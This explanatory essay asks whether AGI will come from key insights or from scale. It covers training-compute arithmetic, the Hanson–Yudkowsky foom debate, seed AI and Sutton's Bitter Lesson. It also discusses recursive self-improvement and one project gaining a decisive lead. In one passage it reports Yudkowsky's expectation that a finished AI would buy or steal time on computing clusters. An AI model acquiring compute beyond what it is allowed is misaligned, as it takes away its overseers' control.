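# Would AGI Come from a Key Insight or from Scale? Early AI-Risk Expectations and the Bitter Lesson

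## What do "insight" and "scale" mean in building AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work people do. Researchers have long disagreed about what it would take to build one. Some expect it to require an insight, meaning a new idea about how to build intelligence, which one person could in principle work out alone. Others expect AGI to come mostly from scale, meaning larger systems trained on more data with more computation, using known methods.

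Many early writers on the dangers of AI leaned towards the view that AGI would come from insight. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied those dangers and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and that faster chips alone would not solve it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued instead that, throughout the field's history, general methods that exploit ever more computation had repeatedly won out. Deep learning, the approach behind today's leading systems, grew much as Sutton described. How much this counts against the early expectation depends on exactly what people expected and on where the boundary lies between insight and scale, which is hard to draw.

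### Training a neural network

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this in each layer, and the numbers from the last layer are its answer. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand.

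To train a network, the developer picks a loss function, a formula that turns the network's errors on a set of examples into one number, and then searches for parameter values that make this number small. The standard method is gradient descent, which Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. Each parameter θ moves to θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is the slope of the loss in the direction of that parameter, and ε is a small step size. Developers usually estimate the slope from a small random sample of examples, which takes far less computation than using all the data for every step. They also keep some examples out of training, because a network can memorise what it has seen, and only new examples can show whether it has found a pattern that holds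 elsewhere.

A language model trains on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its task is to predict the next token. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. This is a large part of why the method can take in so much data.

This procedure uses human ideas in only a few places. People design the network's architecture, choose the loss and the update rule, and decide what data to use, but they don't write in the rules of grammar. Once the procedure works, a developer can often get a better model by running it with more parameters and more text.

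### Counting the arithmetic

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A FLOP is an amount of computation, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union, defines it the same way.

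A short calculation gives a good estimate of it. Running a token through the network, the forward pass, uses each parameter about once, for one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters that makes about 2N operations per token. Training needs a backward pass as well, which works out how the loss depends on every parameter and on every intermediate result, and costs about twice as much, or 4N. So Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put training at about 6N operations per token, and a model that trains on D tokens costs about

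C ≈ 6ND.

Inference, or running a trained model to produce output, needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token. Both formulas assume that the network uses all its parameters for every token. They also leave out the computation that relates each token to the others in the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that this term is small when the model is large and the text is fairly short.

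The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training data, which takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, to train. By the inference formula, the same model would need about 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, so the computation used to train it would be enough for nearly ten billion such answers. Dividing 6ND by 2N shows that the computation used to train a model of any size could generate 3D tokens, three times as many as the model trained on. Anyone with the hardware to train a large model therefore has the hardware to run a great many copies of it.

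An outsider who does not know N or D can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks such figures. An H100, the Nvidia chip often used as a yardstick, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At half that speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples, a run of that size would take a single chip about 32,000 years, or a hundred thousand chips about four months.

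Training and inference have become harder to separate than the formulas suggest. Developers now have models generate text and then train on the best of it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gain part of their ability from computation at the moment of use. Erben and colleagues warn that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability for such reasons. Under the Commission's rules, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts as training.

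The headline computation figure for a model leaves out experiments run only to learn how to train it, and these use a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computation in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that most of the research-and-training share went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. The search for new ideas, which sounds like the opposite of scale, therefore also uses a great many chips.

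### Computation, data and algorithms

Computation is the easiest to measure of three separate inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train frontier language models, those at or near the highest capability of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, roughly 10,000-fold in all.

The second input is data, and its quality matters as well as its quantity. The third is algorithms, which here means the architecture, the update rule and the rest of the training recipe. People often group data and algorithms together, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the pair "software". The usual measure of improvement in either is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If a new recipe needs one unit of compute to achieve what used to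 take four, its gain is 4.

There is good reason to treat data separately from algorithms and computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using combinations of public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a gain of 12.0 and better recipes for only 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models. Even so, much of what looks like the result of clever algorithms may come from patiently filtering web pages, which is neither a deep insight nor more computation.

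Algorithmic advances range from founding insights to small improvements. A founding insight changes what kind of system people build, and can open a new paradigm (a family of methods that share a basic learning approach). Most algorithmic work produces smaller improvements, such as a better way of keeping numbers in range between layers or a better schedule for the step size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of such changes on small models, one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. The early writers on AI risk had founding insights in mind. Progress through many small improvements would favour a different sort of organisation, one with many engineers and enough chips to test hundreds of ideas, most of which fail.

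The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, shows why even a founding insight is hard to separate from scale. Its main predecessor for text, the recurrent network, processes tokens one at a time because each step needs the result of the last. This leaves much of a modern AI chip idle, since the chip gets its speed from doing thousands of operations at once. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage together. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reported better translations after much less training time, and listed parallel processing as one of the transformer's advantages.

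The transformer was a real idea, published by eight people, but its value depended on how much compute its users had. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. For the step from the LSTM to an early transformer alone, they extrapolate a 352-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. That last figure is shaky because, as Epoch AI points out, their LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the trend had to be extended across five orders of magnitude. It is easier to believe that the gain grows with the budget than that it reaches this exact size. These figures also count only operations, so they leave out the time saved by parallel processing.

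The transformer's importance is hard to credit to insight or scale alone. On a small, fixed budget, it would have been a useful improvement and perhaps little more. But without it, or something like it, a good deal of the later spending on chips would have achieved much less. Patel and Han similarly argue that the main contribution of model research in general is to make larger amounts of computation usable.

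### Five claims inside one expectation

"AGI will come from a key insight" is too loose to test. The early expectation, in its full form, contains at least five claims.

1. Few insights are needed. A handful of founding ideas separates existing programs from AGI, and the rest is routine engineering.
2. A small team can find them. Talent matters more than headcount or money.
3. Hardware is already sufficient. Existing computers, perhaps even cheap ones, could run AGI if someone knew the right program.
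4. The work stays secret. Outsiders, including governments and rivals, learn of the project late or only after it has succeeded.
5. The gain is sudden. Capability jumps when the last piece falls into place, with little warning from weaker systems beforehand.

Each of these claims could be right or wrong independently of the others. A small group, working largely at Google, developed the transformer and published it immediately, and the transformer's advantage grew over years as budgets rose. Even "small team" needs qualification here, because the group had access to a rich company's chips. The Manhattan Project stayed secret while employing more than 100,000 people. AGI might need dozens of insights and still run on a desktop computer, or it might need only one insight but also a billion-dollar data centre.

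The claims support each other, though, and the others depend most on the one about hardware. If existing computers are enough, a small team can afford them and doesn't need a giant building that would reveal the project. A missing idea could also take effect as soon as someone found it, because the machines to run it would already exist. If AGI needs vast computation, the other claims lose much of their support, though they could still be true.

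The hardware claim is also the hardest to refute. Even if known methods need 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some level of ability, an undiscovered method might need far less. Evidence from deep learning can make the claim look less likely and show which methods worked first, but it cannot establish how much computation the best possible program would need.

### Timeline

- 1965: Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argues that a machine far beyond any human intellect could design even better machines.
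- 1997: A chess computer that relies on massive search defeats the world champion, Garry Kasparov.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, helps to start the deep learning boom.
- June 2017: Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer.
- March 2019: Sutton publishes *The Bitter Lesson*.
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, data and training compute.
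- September 2024: OpenAI releases its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.
- November 2025: OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicts a new "age of research" from 2026, after five years of scaling, as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports.
- November 2026: Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, against $433 million in all of 2023.

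## Why did early AI-risk writers expect AGI from a small team?

The expectation grew out of a 1965 argument about machines designing better machines, which had nothing to do with teams. The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological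 Singularity*.

This argument does not require the first machine to be small or cheap, and Good did not expect it to be. He expected building it to take both insight and scale. He thought it would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that nobody could design it without understanding more about the brain, or about thought, or both. He granted computers a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but in a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he judged that the machine would probably still need to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once, as the chips that train neural networks now do.

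Later writers kept Good's feedback loop but changed where it starts. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a process that snowballs once AI passes some threshold. If the right ideas are enough to reach that threshold, the first group to get there could be quite small.

### From Good's machine to the seed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, put the threshold well below human ability. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list post from November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its own architecture. Such an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create new infrastructure through nanotechnology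 (atomic-scale manufacturing).

This leaves programmers much less to do than in Good's account, because they only have to build something that can start improving itself, not something already better than any human. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, says the initial program would probably have minimal intelligence and emphasizes choosing adequate starting conditions. The role of hardware also changes. In the 1999 post, hardware limits how far the AI can improve, but the post doesn't suggest that a shortage of it would keep the AI from starting to improve.

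Yudkowsky expected the seed to be complex. *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) divides general intelligence into many specialised, interdependent processes and arranges them on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A team following that plan would have many parts to design, and the work might take a long time. The team could still be small because it would have the right theory.

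He had also stopped trying to predict AGI from the growth of computing power, as he recounted in a 2008 blog post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). As a younger man he had extrapolated to the date of "human-equivalent hardware", in the style of the roboticist Hans Moravec. He later decided that such estimates meant little unless programmers copied the brain's algorithms, because the amount of hardware needed depended on how smart the programmers were. If he was right, the computers of the day might already have been enough for AGI.

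### The case for ten insights

Robin Hanson, the other debater, is an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. In 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on their shared blog about "foom", their word for an AI improving itself far beyond everything around it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition in which this takes weeks or hours. The two debated again in June 2011, live for ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.

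Hanson listed the points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed. These included that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that writing an AI by hand would take "a few big and lots of little insights". They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

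Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Programmers with insights into intelligence might therefore gain a sudden advantage over programmers without them. He also ranked ideas above resources more generally, because he saw all design as a search through possibilities in which the quality of the search matters more than the material that goes into it. Evolution acted on whole species for millions of years, yet human engineers can design things in an afternoon that it never produced. Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's definition but replied that insights differ enormously in scope, and guessed that a great many are narrow and very few are broad.

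At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described what he expected as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a programming team much like the AGI projects of the day finds some deep new insights and combines them with insights that other scientists have published. The team works in its basement for a while and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. This is likely only if few insights are missing, and he gave several reasons to think that few are.

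He began by saying that human DNA amounts to about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which is probably junk, and that its 30,000 or so genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. The cerebral cortex has 52 major areas on each side. The brain did not seem very complicated to him compared with Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system of the time. He concluded that its design was unlikely to involve a thousand deep mathematical insights.

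His figures leave at most 75 megabytes for everything. That is less than a hundredth of a bit for each of the brain's roughly hundred billion neurons, so the genome cannot contain a wiring list and has to encode rules by which a brain grows and learns. This is a good argument that the starting design of a mind can be compact. It does not limit how much experience or computation that design then needs, or show how long people will take to find it. Language models have the same form, a fairly short program that gets nearly all its knowledge from training, so someone who believed entirely in scale could still accept the genome argument.

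Yudkowsky next compared humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA and separated only some five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built major new machinery in the human brain. Scans show almost the same brain areas in both species, with some of them larger in humans. The human brain is about four times as large, but four chimpanzees together cannot compete with one person, and no chimpanzee does science. He inferred that a small change in the design of a mind can make a huge difference to what it can do, just as a phone number with only 90% of its digits right does not reach the person you are calling.

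Hanson thought culture explained most of the gap. Language allowed humans to pass on what they learned and add to it, and such culture yields little until it has enough support, then yields a lot. He attributed chimpanzees' uselessness in even simple jobs to temperament, since people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species. He granted that something important had changed in humans, but wanted to know how many more changes like it remained to be found. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help answer that question, because it is a single case.

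The comparison also complicates the contrast between insight and scale. If the human brain is largely a bigger version of the chimpanzee's, that suggests enlarging a known design can produce new abilities. Yudkowsky came close to this conclusion when he argued that a brain of twice the size, properly integrated, gains far more than two brains that can only talk to each other, and that an AI able to expand its own processing would benefit in the same way. But he was describing an AI that already worked, and he didn't suggest that a team could build one by enlarging the programs of 2011.

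Yudkowsky based his estimate of ten on going through *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* to see what researchers did and did not understand. He counted the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning as one insight, into the nature of causality, and guessed that AI needed "about ten more insights" of that size. He said the number was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred.

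Yudkowsky presented this estimate as an intuition, and it deserves about as much weight as one, because there is no agreed way to count insights. The transformer, for example, could be one insight of Pearl's size or three smaller ones. A little later in the debate, Hanson objected that the scenario needed a whole series of powerful architectural discoveries, and Yudkowsky answered that one or two seemed enough. The two estimates are consistent if building a working AI takes ten insights and putting it far ahead of its rivals takes only one or two, but neither man said so. The team also did not have to find all the insights itself. Yudkowsky imagined it holding perhaps five of its own while industry published another ten, and he got a laugh by saying that his institute planned to keep its important insights private and hoped everyone else would release theirs.

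An audience member asked whether a government might do the same thing in secret. Yudkowsky was not very afraid of that. He thought AI needed good methodology, good selection of people and the freedom to do speculative work, rather than "warm bodies" or "warm computers" thrown at the problem. He thought governments had been tremendously bad at providing these conditions, and that funders wanted a progress report in two years. He said elsewhere in the debate that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers but not the progress.

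This view rested on a distinction between difficulty and confusion. We know why it is difficult to build a star: someone would have to gather an immense amount of hydrogen in one place. We don't know how to build a mind, so the task may feel immensely difficult only because we are confused, and the work left once we understand it might be modest. He was right that confusion can make a problem seem harder than it is, but someone who is confused about a problem also can't tell that it will turn out to be easy. A mind might need a huge quantity of something, as a star does.

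Computation played a late role in Yudkowsky's account. He expected the finished AI to run on chips that cycle two billion times a second, compared with about two hundred for neurons, and then to buy or steal time on large computing clusters. This comparison of clock speeds leaves out how many operations happen in each cycle. Good had acknowledged computers' speed advantage 46 years earlier, but he still wanted a massively parallel machine for this reason.

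### Engelbart's team

Hanson had opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement, keeping the main results to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would persuade them to invest. He thought that no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

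His real case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for human thought, and then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In San Francisco in 1968, the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. If having a few key insights early could let a small group overtake everyone else, this group had an excellent chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools do not seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

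Hanson doubted that more foresight would have saved Engelbart's project. He thought Engelbart would have done little better even if he had travelled forward in time and watched a demonstration of modern software. A tool becomes effective through thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it, which a small team in a basement doesn't have.

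Yudkowsky's answer relied on a comparison with a nuclear reactor. In the pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, k was the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. With k at 1.0006, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Improvements to an AI work in roughly the same way. If each one leads on average to k more of equal size, a single improvement eventually produces a total gain of 1 + k + k² + … times its own size. This total equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and grows without limit when k is 1 or more. At k = 0.5, the total gain is only twice the first one. Yudkowsky warned that the analogy is loose, since a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time.

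On this account, Engelbart failed because his k was tiny. A word processor helps with typing, but most of the work of writing happens in the brain, which his software couldn't improve. If Engelbart overestimated the share of typing by a factor of ten, a gain he expected to be 20% would have been 2%. His team also produced only a small part of the progress it depended on. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work yields an overall gain of 0.5%. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrites itself would be different because it improves the thing that does the thinking.

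This is a convincing explanation of Engelbart's failure. It implies that a project can pull far ahead of the rest of the world only if it contains most of whatever drives its progress. Yudkowsky noted that someone who writes better software still has to go to Intel for chips and to the electric company for power. Scaling increases that dependence. A developer whose models improve largely because it buys more chips gets much of its progress from chip factories and power stations, which its AI can't simply rewrite. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, this lowers k for any single project, although it need not lower k for the industry as a whole.

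### Architecture or content

The deeper disagreement was about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky credited architecture, the basic structure that lets a mind learn and grow, while Hanson credited content, the enormous stock of facts, routines and strategies a mind has picked up. On Hanson's view, a new AI in a basement would have almost no content and would be competing with a civilisation that had been collecting it for a very long time.

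Both men admired Eurisko, a 1980s program that could modify itself, but they drew opposite lessons from it. Its growth slowed and then stopped. Its author, Douglas Lenat, decided that architecture was overrated and that Eurisko had stalled because it had too little knowledge. He started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read and learn by itself. Hanson found this reasonable.

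Yudkowsky thought that Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but most of what Cyc seemed to know would vanish. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of a moon. Hanson objected that replacing words with random strings would ruin a person's conversation too. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Cyc's record is strong evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence about whether a capable mind needs a lot of knowledge, because the mind could acquire it in some other way.

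Hanson's favourite comparison for a mind was a city. New York has plenty of design faults, and a planner could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there. New York is valuable because of the many people in it and the particular things they do. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a machine with a definite design and function.

Hanson also drew on research into innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small steps, like those that made locomotives faster and more efficient. Yudkowsky had a reason to distrust such evidence about minds, which is that healthy humans all share the same basic design. If a complex piece of mental machinery needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand (0.5 to the tenth power) would inherit the complete set, so evolution can't maintain such machinery in some people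 and not in others. Economic history therefore covers only competition among minds with one architecture, and we can't learn from it what happens when a different one appears. This is probably his best reply to Hanson, but it only removes a reason for doubt and gives no positive reason to expect the new architecture from a small team.

Hanson pressed this point, arguing that fast chips and editable code would be available to every AI project and so could not explain why one would beat all the others. To win, a single team would need an architectural discovery of its own, powerful enough to outweigh everything its competitors were learning from one another.

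After the live debate, Hanson added that most of AI's successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. He cited Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as an example of integrating many small contributions. He also cited the AI researcher Peter Norvig's view that masses of data beat elegant theories. He expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". This is the closest the exchange comes to the case for scale, although Hanson pictured AI development as something like the car industry, with many firms supplying one another and building to common standards.

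### What lets one competitor run away

The dispute about insights mattered because it affected whether one project could dominate. In November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in any contest gets ahead of the rest. He meant the list to cover firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones as much as AI.

Some of these factors widen the gap between competitors. Competitors may start with unequal resources, or each win may make the next one easier. The prize may cost much less to seize than it is worth. Legal barriers may keep firms from sharing what they know. Hanson called the factor closest to Yudkowsky's ten insights "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices and a firm that gets them right moves far ahead of the others.

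Other factors narrow the gap. If firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's gains are partly its suppliers' gains. Leaks let laggards copy the leader, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Antitrust law can keep a winner from gaining too much. Firms that own shares in each other mind less when another succeeds. If each competitor can adapt to a different niche, they may all survive. Adding competitors has a mixed effect, because it increases the best competitor's lead over the average but reduces its lead over the second best.

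Hanson used these factors to interpret history. Life on Earth appears to descend from one form that eliminated every other. Farming spread more evenly, roughly half through farmers taking new territory and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Industry gave northern Europe a large advantage, but Edinburgh, where he thought it began, did not take over the world. He attributed the trend towards equality mainly to information leaking more easily, and expected it to continue.

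Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it, most importantly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought that recursivity, large differences in design and the tendency of wins to lead to further wins explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

The list shows that scale could make it either more or less likely that one project gets far ahead. If progress comes from thousands of modest improvements, design is less lumpy and a lone genius has less of an advantage. But if progress also takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, resources become far more unequal, and a rich project could still end up well ahead of the rest.

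### How widely people held the view

Many people who took AI seriously rejected the idea that a small team would build AGI in a basement. Hanson said that most senior AI researchers considered a foom very unlikely, and he pointed to a panel of the AAAI, the field's main American society, that had come out against the idea. Yudkowsky said he would like to see that poll, because he could name researchers on the other side. The audience at their Jane Street debate voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate, 45 people agreed with Yudkowsky that they would and 40 disagreed. Afterwards, twenty fewer people took a side, with 32 agreeing and 33 disagreeing.

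Others doubted the feedback loop itself. J. S. Hall accepted for the sake of argument that humans could eventually create an artificial mind equal to their own, and that this mind could create another of the same level, but he objected that it does not follow that either could go on improving itself without limit. The loop may still be possible, but anyone who relies on it has to argue for more than the possibility of human-level AI.

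Hanson himself expected machine intelligence to come first from whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer. He guessed that this would take two to six decades. Emulation needs good scanners, accurate models of brain cells and a lot of cheap computing, but it could succeed without anyone understanding intelligence. If scanning were the last obstacle, Hanson expected a big consortium to form and pay for the final scan. He admitted that a nearly correct copy of a brain does nothing useful, so emulation would go from useless to useful abruptly, and that a first mover could gain a great deal if computing were already cheap when the last missing technology arrived. Two guest writers in the 2008 exchange, James Miller and Carl Shulman, also discussed emulation and worried about what states would do. Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries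 racing to build the first emulations.

Yudkowsky cared more about who was on the team than about its size. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), he said that the work did not necessarily have to happen in "MIRI's basement". He also said that he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project on the verge of destroying the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

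### Which premises could scaling refute?

Yudkowsky's forecast of how AGI would arrive rested partly on general claims about minds, but evidence from deep learning bears much more on the forecast than on those claims. His remark about warm computers is the most vulnerable to this evidence. If models keep gaining ability as developers add computation and data, then throwing computers at the problem works, at least until the gains stop. His prediction of a small team in a basement would also be wrong if the first AGI came from a company with thousands of employees and an enormous data centre, even if a cleverer group could have managed with less.

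Yudkowsky's estimate of ten insights could fail in a way he did not anticipate. If the methods of the 2020s, with many small refinements and much more computation, turn out to be enough, then few deep insights were still missing in 2011, possibly fewer than ten. Yudkowsky would have been right that the list was short but wrong to expect that a short list would favour a small team. Hanson would have been right about the thousands of small contributions, whether or not they came from the broad community of users and builders he had in mind.

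Scaling doesn't rule out a much more efficient design, and the human brain is a reason to suspect that one exists, since it learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. Good's feedback loop also remains possible. It requires a machine that is good at designing machines, whatever the size of its owner. A company with a hundred thousand chips can run the loop at least as well as a small team can, and it has the hardware to test the next version.

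## What is the bitter lesson, and what do scaling laws add to it?

In 2011, Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of throwing "warm computers" at AI, rejecting what Sutton later described as the main pattern in the field's history. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. "The Bitter Lesson," his essay of March 2019, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation proved the most effective by a large margin. Researchers usually started by building their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helped in the short term, but progress then levelled off, and eventually the built-in knowledge got in the way.

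Sutton's explanation was that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. A research project lasts only a few years, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed, and the main way to do better is then to add human knowledge. But soon after the project ends, far more computation is available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

### Four cases

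The program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and Sutton recalls that they took the result badly. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play that way.

Computer Go research followed the same pattern twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into trying to use knowledge of the game to avoid search. The programs that succeeded combined search with learning from self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns a value function, an estimate of how good each position is.

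In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to systems built on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and rely on statistics and much more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or hand-designed features of image patches. Neural networks replaced these methods and build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

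An advocate of the lesson chose these four cases in hindsight, and he did not count the general methods that researchers scaled up without success. But the cases were among the field's central problems, and an equally prominent list of counterexamples would be hard to compile.

### Which ideas survive

Sutton's argument leaves a role for ideas, though many readers took him to mean that ideas don't matter. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, from ICLR Blogposts, separates a "soft" reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Sutton's essay supports only the soft reading. Somebody had to invent search and learning, the two methods he favours, and he says that progress in speech recognition needed a way to use the computation as well as the computation itself.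 In 2025 he described AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program, with an innovation in how it searched.

Sutton wanted researchers to stop building the contents of minds, such as simple theories of space, objects or symmetry, into their systems. He thought the world was too complex for that, and wanted them to build in only the methods a machine could use to discover such things.

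The lesson is therefore a claim about which insights last. An idea that substitutes for computation becomes less valuable as computation gets cheaper, while one that makes more computation useful becomes more valuable, as the transformer did. On this view, AGI could still need a new insight. But the lesson weakens the early expectation that a small team in a basement could build it, because the kind of insight Sutton would expect to succeed works best on a very large computer, which such a team doesn't have.

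### Brooks and Welling reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He mainly objected that deep learning had moved the human work rather than removed it. People designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They also choose the architecture for each problem and build and label the training sets. He gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would make this mistake, because we know that stop signs are red. It is hard for a network to learn to recover an object's true colour from camera pixels with only tens of millions of images. Brooks argued that adding more images to teach the network this would build in knowledge just as surely as programming it.

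Brooks also worried about how much data, money and energy neural networks required. They needed up to billions of examples where a person might need a handful, and only very large companies could afford to train many of these networks. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain uses 20. Some chip designers were reporting that computation on a chip was doubling every twenty years instead of every year.

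His point about where the human work goes has held up well. It fits Patel and Han's finding that better data contributed more than better model recipes. He was also right that training would move out of reach of universities. But he called this unsustainable, and since 2020 the computation used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year by Epoch AI's count. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, gives a factor of only 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 3.5 must come mainly from buying more chips and running them for longer. Sutton named the falling price of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson, but in the years after he published it, willingness to spend contributed more to the growth in computation.

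Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied in April 2019 with *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He agreed with much of the essay but thought it neglected data. A developer with plenty of data can assume little and let the system learn the pattern, but one with too little has to make up for it with human assumptions. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs because its designers know the rules exactly, but a self-driving car has no perfect simulator of the street and will keep encountering rare situations.

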